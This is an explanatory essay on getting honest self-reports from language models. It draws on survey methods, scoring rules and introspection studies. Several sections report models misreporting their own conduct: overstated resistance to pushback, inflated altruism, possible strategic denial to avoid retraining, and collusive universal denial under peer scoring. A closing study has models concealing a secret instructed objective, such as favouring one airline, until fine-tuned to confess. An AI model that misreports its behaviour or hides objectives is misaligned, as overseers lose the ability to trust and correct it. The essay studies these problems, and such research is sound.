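# Asking AI systems about others instead of themselves as a way to get honest reports

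## Honest reports and the two ways of asking about others

Asking about others is a family of methods for getting honest reports from respondents whose direct answers about themselves are open to doubt. Survey researchers and economists developed these methods for people, and researchers now try them on large language models. Some methods change whom the question is about, replacing "what would you do?" with "what would AI systems do?" or "what would people do?". Others keep the question the same and reward each answer according to how it compares with other respondents' answers. An honest report matches what the respondent believes, so it can still be wrong.

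*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) described a situation to Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, in which an assistant has answered a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then insists on a different option. Asked in how many of 100 such situations it would give up its answer, the model replied 0, whatever the academic subject of the question. But the model seems to behave differently in practice. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) showed the same model an argument for a wrong option after it had answered correctly, and it dropped the correct answer 75.8% of the time.

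The 75.8% was measured under argument, which is a different kind of pressure from a user's insistence, so it doesn't show exactly how far off the 0 was. But Blandfort and Pawar also measured Llama under insistence, and its rate varied by subject, so the true rate could not have been zero.

### Why a self-report fails

The simplest explanation of the false "never" is that the model does not know. Scientific American describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude, asked how it had solved an equation, gave a textbook explanation that did not match its inner workings. Ignorance is, if anything, easier to understand when the question is how often a model does something. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model's tendency across many conversations does not appear in any single run. It exists in the weights as a way of responding, and nothing in training rewards the model for keeping track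 of it. Outsiders can sometimes see such tendencies even when the model doesn't report them accurately. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters found stable differences in how guarded the models were, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' descriptions of their own guardedness.

Training may also have taught the model to describe itself favourably. Developers tend to reward answers like "I would not do that", whether or not they are true. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared how altruistic 24 models claimed to be with how altruistically they chose. On average, the models claimed 77.5% altruism and showed 65.6%, and 18 of the 24 overstated their altruism by more than five points. Models may also misjudge themselves in ways that flattery doesn't explain. In *Your LLM, Your Style*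 (2026), questionnaire answers differed from behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average, and the widest gap was often unflattering, because models described themselves as more prone to rash, emotional decisions than they were in concrete scenarios.

Strategic misreporting requires more of the model, which would have to know that it gives in and deny it because it expects an admission to have consequences, such as retraining. The evidence for this is much weaker. Blandfort and Pawar gave models deniable ways to confess, for example by stating only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, and found no hidden self-knowledge across the pool of models. This is some evidence against concealment, but it is not conclusive because, as they point out, a sincere self-image picked up second-hand can produce the same transcript as a consistent lie. Llama's "0" alone is not enough to tell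 which of these it was.

An indirect question helps most against trained flattery. If the word "you" triggers a model's habit of denial, a question about AI systems in general avoids the trigger, and the model can report what it has learned about how assistants behave. The indirect question helps less when the model doesn't know the answer about itself. It can offer general knowledge, but this will be right about the model only to the extent that the model is typical, and no wording or reward can extract a belief it does not hold. A strategic model may realize that the asker will treat its general answer as evidence about the model itself, which gives it the same motive to shade that answer. Rewards are more likely to work in this case, because they can make honesty the better choice if the model cares more about the reward than about whatever it would lose by admitting the truth.

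### Honesty and accuracy

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally distinguish honest answers from truthful ones. An answer is honest if it names the value that the respondent considers most probable, given what it has observed, and truthful if it names the actual value. They use an AI system's "belief" to mean the probabilities in its model of the world, and take no position on whether the system has a mind.

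Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. The linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats the call, which is honest but false. A second referee has perfect linesmen but is convinced they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct report. He is honest too. The first referee lacked information, while the second had all the information he needed but a bad model of the world. Llama's "0" could be the second referee's kind of mistake. If the model's best guess is that it never gives in, the answer is an honest report but a poor forecast.

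How useful an honest report is depends on what it is about. For facts about the world, such as whether option B is the correct answer, Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable respondent with enough information gives the true answer exactly when it gives the honest one. For opinions, such as whether an explanation was pleasant to read, there is nothing further to check, so honesty is all the asker can want. Questions about the respondent's own conduct are harder because they have true answers, but the respondent may be no better placed to know them than a stranger with the same information. The asker may therefore learn little from even a perfectly honest answer.

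Rewarding true answers encourages honesty when somebody can check the answers reliably. For example, a referee who earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review upholds does best by making the call that seems most likely to be correct. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if the checker's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every fully capable system ends up giving the answers the checker will approve of rather than its own best guess. Even if the checker makes no mistakes during training but would err on some cases outside it, a training method that does not discriminate among equally capable systems may still produce one that predicts the checker. This creates a need for methods that either avoid the respondent's reasons for misreporting or do not require an answer key.

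### Two families of remedy

The first family changes the subject of the question. In the opening case, the asker asks Llama how often a capable AI assistant would give up a correct answer, instead of how often Llama itself would, and treats the reply as an estimate for Llama. The rest of the question stays the same, including the request for a number out of 100. The change doesn't help in the opening case, because Llama also answered 0 about the capable assistant for the academic subject that Blandfort and Pawar use as their illustration. Averaged over the models they tested, however, models' estimates of how often they themselves would give in were 8 points below the measured rates, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 5 points above. Asking the general question therefore removes the flattering bias on average, but not necessarily for a particular model.

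The second family keeps the question and changes how the asker scores the answer. The asker puts "would you give in?" to Llama and several other models, and scores their answers without measuring anyone's behaviour. The Bayesian Truth Serum asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Peer prediction rewards a report for how well it helps predict another respondent's report. Both methods assume that a respondent's own belief is evidence about what others believe, so a false report discards information that the scoring rule rewards.

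When the respondent is a language model, the "payment" may be a reward during training, or it may be only a score the asker uses to rank answers afterwards, which gives the model no motive to be honest. Friedl and colleagues also distinguish payment schemes from training a system to be honest. A payment scheme takes the respondent's goals as given and makes honesty worthwhile on that occasion, as an auction can make it worthwhile to bid what you think the object is worth. Training a system to be honest is more ambitious, because the honesty has to persist in conversations where no payment follows.

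### How the scoring works

The second family uses ideas from probability and game theory, which this small example introduces with invented numbers. Two models, A and B, are asked "do you give in under pushback?". Each has a private impression of its own conduct, either "I give in" or "I hold firm". This impression is a signal, meaning private information or an opinion held before reporting. It is unknown whether giving in is common or rare among current models. If it is common, 80% of models have the impression that they give in, compared with 20% if it is rare.

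A and B both initially think "common" and "rare" are equally likely, and both accept the 80% and 20% figures. This is the assumption of a common prior, which means that all respondents begin with the same beliefs about how signals are distributed, and their beliefs differ only because of the signals they receive.

Suppose A's signal is "I give in". That makes it more likely that giving in is common, and by Bayes' rule A's probability for "common" rises from 50% to 80%. A can now work out the chance that B has the same signal:

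0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If A's signal had been "I hold firm", the same calculation would have given 0.32. A's signal is therefore evidence about B, and the scoring rules make use of this.

The calculation assumes that the signals are independent given the truth. If giving in is common, B has an 80% chance of getting the signal "I give in" whatever A's signal was, so the two signals are related only because both depend on the truth. The assumption fails if A and B formed their impressions from the same articles about chatbots giving in. They would then tend to agree even where the articles were wrong, so their agreement would be evidence of what the articles said.

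Next comes the payment. The logarithmic scoring rule asks for a probability and pays the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If A forecasts a 68% chance that B will answer "I give in", A receives ln 0.68 = −0.39 when B does and ln 0.32 = −1.14 when B does not. (The scores are never positive, but the asker can add a constant to all of them without changing anyone's incentives.) Assuming that B answers honestly, A expects

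0.68 × (−0.39) + 0.32 × (−1.14) = −0.63

A bolder forecast of 90% would score −0.81 on average, and a cautious 50% would score −0.69. In general, a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is largest when q equals p. A rule with that property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty especially heavily. If the asker scored Llama against its measured behavior, a forecast of 0% would score minus infinity the first time the model gave in.

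That last use needs the measured truth, but the asker can use B's answer instead. A now gives only its answer, which the asker converts into a probability that B will say "I give in". The probability is 68% if A said the same and 32% if A said "I hold firm". Once B has answered, the asker scores this forecast with the logarithmic rule, and scores B against A's answer in the same way. If B is honest and A's signal is "I give in", A's expected score is −0.63 for admitting it and −0.90 for denying it. The expected scores for honesty and dishonesty are the same when the signals are reversed, and the same for B. Neither model can raise its expected score by being dishonest while the other is honest, so honesty by both is an equilibrium.

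Honesty is not the only equilibrium of this scheme. Suppose both models always answer "I hold firm", whatever their signals. Each answer then produces a 68% forecast that the other model will give the same answer, which it always does, so each model scores −0.39 every time. A model that instead admitted giving in would score −1.14. Universal denial is therefore also stable, and it scores better than honesty. This could plausibly happen with language models. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about misusing tools under pressure, every model in their pool gave the same flat denial, even though none was rewarded for agreeing.

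## Indirect questions and expectation polls among people

Survey researchers faced the problem of flattering self-reports long before language models existed. The World Bank, for example, wants to know how much firms pay in bribes, but few managers would admit to paying them. Its interviewers therefore mention that officials sometimes expect gifts and informal payments, and ask what percentage of annual sales "establishments like this one" pay (Clarke, 2024, *Estimating How Firm Characteristics Affect Corruption Using Enterprise Survey Data*).

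Suppose a manager answers 5%. This could be a confession, since the wording lets the manager report what their own firm pays without admitting to a crime. It could also be projection, the tendency to base guesses about others on oneself. A manager who has little idea what other firms pay may start from their own firm's payments, which then influence the answer without determining it. Or the manager may have learned from competitors and customers what firms in the trade pay and be giving an honest estimate, in which case their own firm may pay nothing.

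The asker should treat the same data differently depending on which of these possibilities is true. If a thousand managers are all describing their own firms, a gap between two answers reflects a real difference between two firms. If they are all estimating the same industry average, the gap is error, and the asker should average the answers to reduce it. If they are projecting, the asker needs to know how much weight they give to their own firms before inferring anything about a particular firm.

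### Indirect questions about embarrassing conduct

*Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of research on subjects such as drug use and abortion, concludes that misreporting is common and depends on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report. It also finds misreporting largely situational, which suggests that different wording could reduce it.

Fisher (1993), in *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning*, tested indirect questions in three studies covering several kinds of consumer product. Some participants were asked about themselves and some about other people. The indirect questions reduced social desirability bias, the error that comes from wanting to avoid embarrassment and make a good impression, on matters subject to social influence, but had no significant effect on socially neutral matters. This helps rule out a general tendency to describe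 other people differently from oneself, which should have appeared on the neutral matters too. Participants also attributed an undesirable trait to an out-group but not to an in-group, which Fisher took as further evidence that they were projecting their own beliefs.

Fisher's findings fit projection well, but they don't rule out other explanations. People may sincerely think that others care more about status than they themselves do, which would also produce a gap on socially loaded matters and none on neutral ones. Ordinary prejudice could explain the out-group result.

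Faunalytics' *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning* reports that 15.6% of the US public said low meat prices mattered more to them than farm animals' well-being, while 67.5% said this was true of the average American. Faunalytics attributes the gap to social desirability bias, but it could equally mean that Americans underestimate one another. Even if every answer were honest and well informed, the 67.5% figure would not measure the share of people who put prices first. If 51% of Americans did, every respondent could correctly say that the average American does.

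Proponents sometimes claim that indirect questions do more than give respondents deniability. The American Marketing Association's *Proven and New Survey Techniques to Obtain Sensitive Information from Consumers* recommends them partly because consumers may be unaware of their own behaviour, such as how often they snack, and yet project it onto others. If that is right, an indirect question could reveal behaviour that respondents could not have reported directly. This assumes that a habit can shape people's guesses about others without their recognising it as their own, which is a much stronger assumption than that people are reluctant to admit their habits.

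The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Can Indirect Questioning Induce Honest Responses on Bribery Experience Surveys?* (2017) presents the main objection to indirect questions as a dilemma. A manager who takes a question about the industry literally will report a belief that may be wrong and may have little to do with the manager's own firm. A manager who realises the question is really about their firm has the same reason to lie as if asked directly. Proponents reply that people may feel protected by plausible deniability even when they can see what the interviewer is after. The post accepts that this is possible, but points out that it is an assumption about psychology that needs evidence.

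The evidence for indirect questions is mixed. The blog describes a 2009 survey of construction firms in Kabul, in which firms that bid only for contracts with international organisations were more likely than firms that also dealt with the Afghan government to say that firms like theirs paid bribes. Most people would expect the opposite if managers were describing their own conduct. The firms without government contracts were probably reporting what they believed about their competitors, although the firms that paid the most bribes may also have been the most reluctant to say so.

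Other researchers first identified managers who were likely to be hiding something, then compared their answers with everyone else's. Clausen, Kraay and Murrell (2010), in *Does respondent reticence affect the results of corruption surveys?*, judged 13.1% of respondents in a Nigerian business survey very likely to be reticent. These respondents admitted to sensitive acts less often than other managers when the wording implied personal wrongdoing. When interviewers asked about "firms in your line of business", the blog reports, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The indirect wording may have made the reticent managers candid, but the difference would also disappear if both groups had answered the literal question about their industry.

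In Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, by contrast, Clarke, Friesenbichler and Wong (2015) found in *Do Indirect Questions Reduce Lying about Corruption?* that reticence greatly affected estimates of corruption from both direct and indirect questions. This suggests that at least some managers saw through the indirect wording and protected themselves. Reticent managers were also less likely to refuse to answer, possibly because they thought a refusal would look like an admission. Excluding managers who refused to answer would therefore not remove those with the most to hide.

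The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Against the "More-Is-Better" Principle in Corruption Survey Design* warns against judging a new wording by whether it produces more admissions, because the wording can also change what respondents understand the question to mean, and so raise the estimate without making anyone more honest. Respondents may also have reasons to exaggerate about others. One reader of the blog's 2017 post suggests that firms with strict anti-bribery policies may overstate bribery in their sector out of frustration with laxer competitors.

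In the World Bank data that Clarke analysed, 111,450 of the 131,476 firms that answered, or 85%, said that firms like theirs paid no bribes. The rest could give the amount as a percentage of sales or in local currency. The median payment was 5% of sales for those who chose percentages and 0.16% for those who chose currency. Clarke found similar discrepancies in questions about power cuts and crime, so the indirect wording was not the cause. But the discrepancy does mean that the answers are rough guesses, whichever firm the managers had in mind. Researchers usually treat the answers as reports about the manager's own firm. Clarke does the same for ease of exposition, but quotes another researcher's remark that this is "hoped and assumed".

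### Hiding the individual answer

Survey researchers have other ways to protect respondents, and these keep the question about the respondent. In randomised response, chance hides what an individual's answer means. Malomo, in a comparison of ways to ask companies about bribery, gives an example in which the respondent privately flips a coin and says yes if it lands heads or if the company has paid a bribe in the past year. Nobody can tell from a "yes" which of these happened. But if a share b of companies paid bribes and everyone follows the instructions, the asker can expect

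share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5b

If 60% say yes, an estimated 20% paid bribes. The added randomness makes this estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

The coin can also be used to detect reticence, as Clausen and colleagues did with a variant of the technique. If someone who answers "no" to seven such questions in a row followed the instructions, they must have thrown seven tails, which has a probability of less than 1%. They more likely ignored the coin because they did not want to say yes.

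A list experiment, also called the unmatched count technique, hides each respondent's answer in a total. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives both the same list of harmless statements, but adds a sensitive statement to one group's list. Respondents say how many statements apply to them, but not which. If the average count is 2.1 with the short list and 2.3 with the long one, the sensitive statement applies to an estimated 20% of people. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Using the Unmatched Count Technique (UCT) to Elicit More Accurate Answers* (2017) discusses the method as a way to get more accurate answers about corruption. According to *Survey approach gleans truer responses to dangerous questions*, published by Quirk's, researchers at the University of Southern California found far lower support for the Chinese Communist Party with a list experiment than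 with direct questions. Researchers have since tried list experiments on language models.

In a newer technique, respondents are given a sensitive question and an innocent one, and say only whether their answers to the two are the same. Tilburg University's *How to prevent social desirability bias in surveys* describes a study that paired a question about illegally obtaining medication with one about buying things online. The researchers used answers to other questions, such as ones about sports and reading, to help estimate how many people had obtained medication illegally, without learning whether any particular person had.

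All these techniques avoid the ambiguity of "firms like yours", because respondents can only be talking about themselves. But they give the asker only a rate for the group, so the asker cannot tell what any one member did. They also assume that respondents know the answer and would give it if they felt safe, so they don't help when respondents don't know.

### Asking voters who will win

Elections are useful for studying what people know about others because the result shows who was right. Pollsters usually ask people how they intend to vote, while an expectation poll asks who they think will win. Few people are embarrassed to name their candidate, so if expectation polls predict the result better, greater candor is unlikely to be the main reason.

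*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared asking people whom they intend to vote for with asking whom they expect to win. It used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that typically asked the same people both questions about a month before a presidential election. The data covered 345 state races from ten elections between 1952 and 2008. The candidate whom most respondents intended to vote for won the state 69.3% of the time, and the candidate whom most expected to win did so 80.9% of the time. In the 76 races where the two questions pointed to different candidates, the expectation question was right 76.3% of the time.

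The survey averaged only 38 respondents per state, so chance in who was sampled strongly affected the results. People also change their minds after a poll, but that explains little of the difference. When interviewers returned after the election and asked respondents how they had voted, the majority matched the state's winner only 70.4% of the time. The respondents' earlier guesses about who would win their state were a better guide to the result than these reported votes.

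Rothschild and Wolfers explain this with a model in which each voter has in effect conducted a small private poll of themselves and people they know. If a candidate has 55% support, a randomly chosen voter's own choice matches the winner 55% of the time. If the voter also knows how 20 friends will vote, and the friends are independent draws from the electorate, the majority among the 21 of them matches the winner 67.9% of the time. The answer to the expectation question therefore reflects all 21 votes, instead of the single vote that the intention question records.

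The model also makes it possible to estimate the size of the private poll. If a candidate will get a share v of the vote and each voter has sampled m people independently, the probability that a voter expects that candidate to win is approximately

Φ(2√m × (v − 0.5))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. A larger m makes voters' expectations respond more sharply to the candidate's real lead. Rothschild and Wolfers found that m was about 11, meaning the voter and ten friends, and their 2011 version of the paper gave the number of friends as ten.

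But friends tend to vote alike, so each one adds less information than a stranger would. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated that slightly less than half the variation in votes was common to a social circle, based on a survey that asked people how their political discussion partners had voted. It would therefore take about twenty real friends to supply as much information as ten independent ones, which is why the November 2012 version gives the number as twenty. The data on expectations cannot be used to distinguish ten independent friends from twenty similar ones. For a candidate with 55% support, though, the voter's chance of picking the winner is closer to 63%, the figure for 11 independent people, than to 67.9%.

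That modest advantage grows when a pollster combines respondents. With 38 independent respondents, a majority of intentions would identify the candidate with 55% support about 73% of the time. If each respondent's expectation were independently right 63% of the time, a majority of expectations would identify that candidate about 95% of the time. The real expectation polls were right 80.9% of the time. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the survey drew each state's respondents from only a few localities, so their private polls were not independent.

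The advantage should be smaller in large polls, where sampling error matters less. Rothschild and Wolfers also collected polls from around the world, most with about 1,000 respondents. In the 90 days before an election, expectations identified the winner in 83.4% of 338 polls and intentions in 75.7%. Much of this gap comes from 36 polls on three Australian elections, and without them the figures are about 83% and 80%. More than 180 days before an election, expectations identified the winner less often than intentions did (47.8% against 62.9%). Australian polls account for this too, because 86 of those 205 polls were about two Australian elections that respondents mostly predicted wrongly. In the remaining polls, expectations did slightly better.

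### Voters' preferences and their forecasts

Voters tend to expect their own side to win. In Rothschild and Wolfers's state data, 70.9% of respondents expected their preferred candidate to carry the state. In October 2024, 56% of Republicans said Donald Trump would definitely win and 42% of Democrats said the same of Kamala Harris, according to Civiqs' *Most Voters Expect a Close Presidential Election, Decided Quickly*. Psychologists have often called this wishful thinking. In the related false consensus effect, people overestimate how common their own opinions and habits are.

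But some projection is reasonable. A voter's own preference is evidence about other voters, just as A's impression of its own conduct, in the earlier example with two models, raised its estimate that B had the same impression. In Rothschild and Wolfers's simple model, a voter who counts their own vote alongside those of ten friends will expect their candidate to win a close race 62.6% of the time, without any wishful thinking. Their fuller model, which allows for similar friends and shared information, explains about half of the difference in expectations between Democrats and Republicans. Wishful thinking may account for some of the rest.

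Projection is also less of a problem when the asker knows which way it pushes the answers and by how much. Rothschild and Wolfers excluded everyone who intended to vote Republican, corrected for the average optimism of the remaining Democrats, and used their expectations to forecast each state's vote. The average error was 5.0 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for a forecast from the voting intentions of the whole sample. A forecast from the expectations of Republicans alone had an even smaller error. An unrepresentative group can therefore give useful information about the whole population. However, someone who asks an indirect question about bribery usually has no past results from which to calculate such a correction.

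### Shared news

The gain from combining respondents' answers depends on the respondents knowing different things. Suppose everyone bases their expectation on the same newspaper forecast, which is right 80% of the time. An expectation poll will then be right 80% of the time whether it has ten respondents or ten thousand, because each answer repeats the same information. When the forecast is wrong, all the respondents will agree on the wrong answer. Language models trained on much the same text could have correlated errors for a similar reason.

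Rothschild and Wolfers looked for signs of this in how much voters disagreed. If voters relied only on shared news, nearly everyone in a state would expect the same candidate to win, even in a close race. Relying on friends and neighbours would instead divide opinion in close races and make it more lopsided as the real margin grew. The data looked much more like the second pattern, and they estimated that shared information explained very little of the variation in expectations. But their data end in 2008 and concern who would win a particular state. In a national race with daily media polls, voters may depend more on the same few sources.

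### The record since

The longest comparison outside the United States supports expectation polls. *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions* (Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, 2021) examined British general elections from 1950 to 2017, using 449 months in which pollsters had asked both questions. A model based on expectations predicted the winning party and the parties' seat shares better than seven models based on intentions. The comparison covers the years before each election as well as the final months, which is another reason to doubt that expectations generally fail at long range.

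PollyVote's *Citizen forecasts* reports a similar result for the seven US presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. Over the last 100 days of the campaigns, expectations had 51% less error than ordinary polls in predicting vote shares, and 6% less than prediction markets. PollyVote, a project that combines election forecasts, has since added the 2016 and 2020 elections to the data behind its formula for turning expectations into vote shares:

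V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

E is the proportion of respondents who expect the incumbent party to win, leaving out other answers, and V is that party's predicted percentage of the two-party vote.

The method did relatively poorly in the 2016 election. Jackson (2024), in *A series of polls asked voters not who they will vote for*, reports that Sabato's Crystal Ball, a forecasting publication at the University of Virginia, cited 2000 and 2016 as examples of how the method is imperfect. In both years the winner lost the popular vote. Knowing how friends plan to vote helps people estimate how many supporters a candidate has, but it gives them little information about whether those supporters live in the states that decide the Electoral College.

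In Crystal Ball's last expectation poll of 2024, taken between September 20 and October 2, 55% of respondents expected Harris to win and 42% expected Trump to win. A majority still expected Harris to win when the question specified the Electoral College. Crystal Ball forecast a Harris victory and said that since 1956 the candidate whom more than half of respondents expected to win had always won. Rothschild and Wolfers's figures contradict this. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, majorities wrongly expected Nixon to win in 1960, Carter in 1980 and Gore in 2000.

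Trump won in 2024. A Cook Political Report poll of battleground states, which Jackson also describes, was wrong too, with 46% expecting Harris to win and 39% expecting Trump. But Leger's *Presidential Election* (2024), from a survey in the last days of the campaign, found 41% expecting Trump to win and 37% expecting Harris, even though slightly more voters intended to vote for Harris. Leger asked its question about a month after Crystal Ball did, so its respondents may have had better information, but the four-point lead could also have been luck.

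The Crystal Ball poll looks better as a forecast of the vote than of the winner. Among respondents who chose one of the two major candidates, 56.7% expected Harris to win, which PollyVote's formula converts into 50.4% of the two-party vote. Harris received 49.19%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. The error was only 1.2 percentage points, but the election was so close that this put the wrong candidate ahead.

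## What a direct question to a model can reach

Expectation polls benefit from what voters know about one another. But if the asker wants to know about one respondent, a question about others misses whatever only that respondent knows. A manager's guess about "firms like yours" is a poor substitute for the manager's own accounts. How much information an indirect question to a language model loses therefore depends on how much the model knows about itself that an outsider doesn't.

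### Privileged access

A model can report correctly on itself without having any special knowledge of itself. A model that reports that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers may be repeating what people have written about language models, and any other model could have given the same answer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) proposes a stricter test. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same evidence does not.

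They tested this with small, checkable facts, such as the second character of the reply a model would give if asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to answer without writing out the reply first. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on equivalent examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted what the first model would do on new kinds of task. Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, while Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the results. A shortage of examples can't explain them either, because GPT-4o's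 accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% however many examples it received.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, even though the new examples included no questions about its own behaviour. The predictions seem to depend on whatever currently produces the replies. The researchers suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the second character. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

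Their result on giving in to users is the most relevant to the false "never" in the opening case. They trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and its predictions were right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for the simplest guess. GPT-4o, trained to predict the same thing about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Both models could learn the tendency from a record of Llama's behaviour, and Llama had no private knowledge of itself that made its predictions better.

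### Similar models as outsiders

Even the successful predictions may not require privileged access. A model that guesses the most natural reply will often be right about itself, because the same learned tendencies produce both the guess and the reply. A very similar model would share those tendencies, so comparing a model with a near-twin is a better test than comparing Llama with GPT-4o. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this test on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They measured the probability each model gave to two sentences that differed slightly in grammar, and also asked the model which sentence was better English. With privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's, but this did not happen.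 The match depended on how similar two models were, and being the same model added nothing.

Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability to self-predict before training. Privileged access may exist but appear only after training. However, Binder and colleagues did not use nearly identical models as the outside predictors, so similarity could still explain some of the advantage they found.

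To be useful, a self-report must also give the asker information they couldn't get as easily elsewhere. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a process that is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same computation or less. They illustrate the problem with weaker definitions using a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody else used, and reports a fever. The report is true, but anyone could have made it by reading the thermometer.

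In one experiment, researchers asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and those that had written a "factual" one reported a low temperature, largely regardless of the actual setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. The test is particularly hard because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its word probabilities, so the only sign of the setting that reaches the network is the words already chosen.

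Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a different problem in experiments that asked models to predict labels derived from their own activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Simple classifiers that saw only the input were as accurate as the models, so the models may have been relying on the input too. Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, which requires a model to represent its own internal states, so simulating a reply would not qualify. This matters less to someone who only wants an accurate report, because a model that can predict its behaviour by simulating it is still useful to ask if outsiders cannot predict that behaviour.

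### Reporting learned preferences

A model might also know why it makes its choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices per character but not the weights.

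In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute when choosing for a character. The answers correlated with the weights implied by the models' actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

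Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to state matching weights without examining how they choose. The comparison with the original models does not settle whether the fine-tuned models had privileged access, because the original models never saw the choices. An outsider who had seen the choices could have estimated the weights too. But someone who hadn't seen them would still learn more by asking the fine-tuned model than by asking what buyers generally want.

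### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can also alter a model's activations and ask whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models when they were asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted their average activations for other words to get a representation of the concept. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a thought, added this representation to their activations, and asked whether they detected anything. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one.

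Models may detect that something is unusual more easily than they can identify it. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). At the best-performing layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable responses but named the right concept in only 13.9%. When it named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Singh and colleagues found that models also reported injections when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. The models may be detecting anything unusual, whether it comes from the text or from interference with their activations.

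Some of this information is also easy to find without asking the model. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. The open model OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, while a simple classifier reading its activations was right 99.1% of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on activations from the model before it had any training. A model can therefore answer correctly by detecting an obvious trace of the disturbance, without having a wider ability to inspect its internal processes.

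Even if a model could reliably detect injected concepts, it would not learn from this how often it gives in to users, because that tendency, unlike an injected concept, does not appear in any single run. Similarly, people can notice that they are angry without knowing how often they lose their temper. A model could simulate its response to one challenge, but to estimate how often it gives in, it would also have to know how its responses vary across users and subjects.

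### Training models to admit things

A model may know the answer and still deny it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to change this with self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. The assistant in these conversations answered a school-level question, correctly in half of them, and then honestly told the user whether the answer was true. They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

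The original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The habit of admitting factual errors had carried over to secret objectives, a very different kind of admission. But the objectives were written in the model's instructions, so it only had to reveal something it could read, and the result doesn't show that it could report a goal acquired in training. The fine-tuning also didn't make the model less likely to carry out the secret objective.

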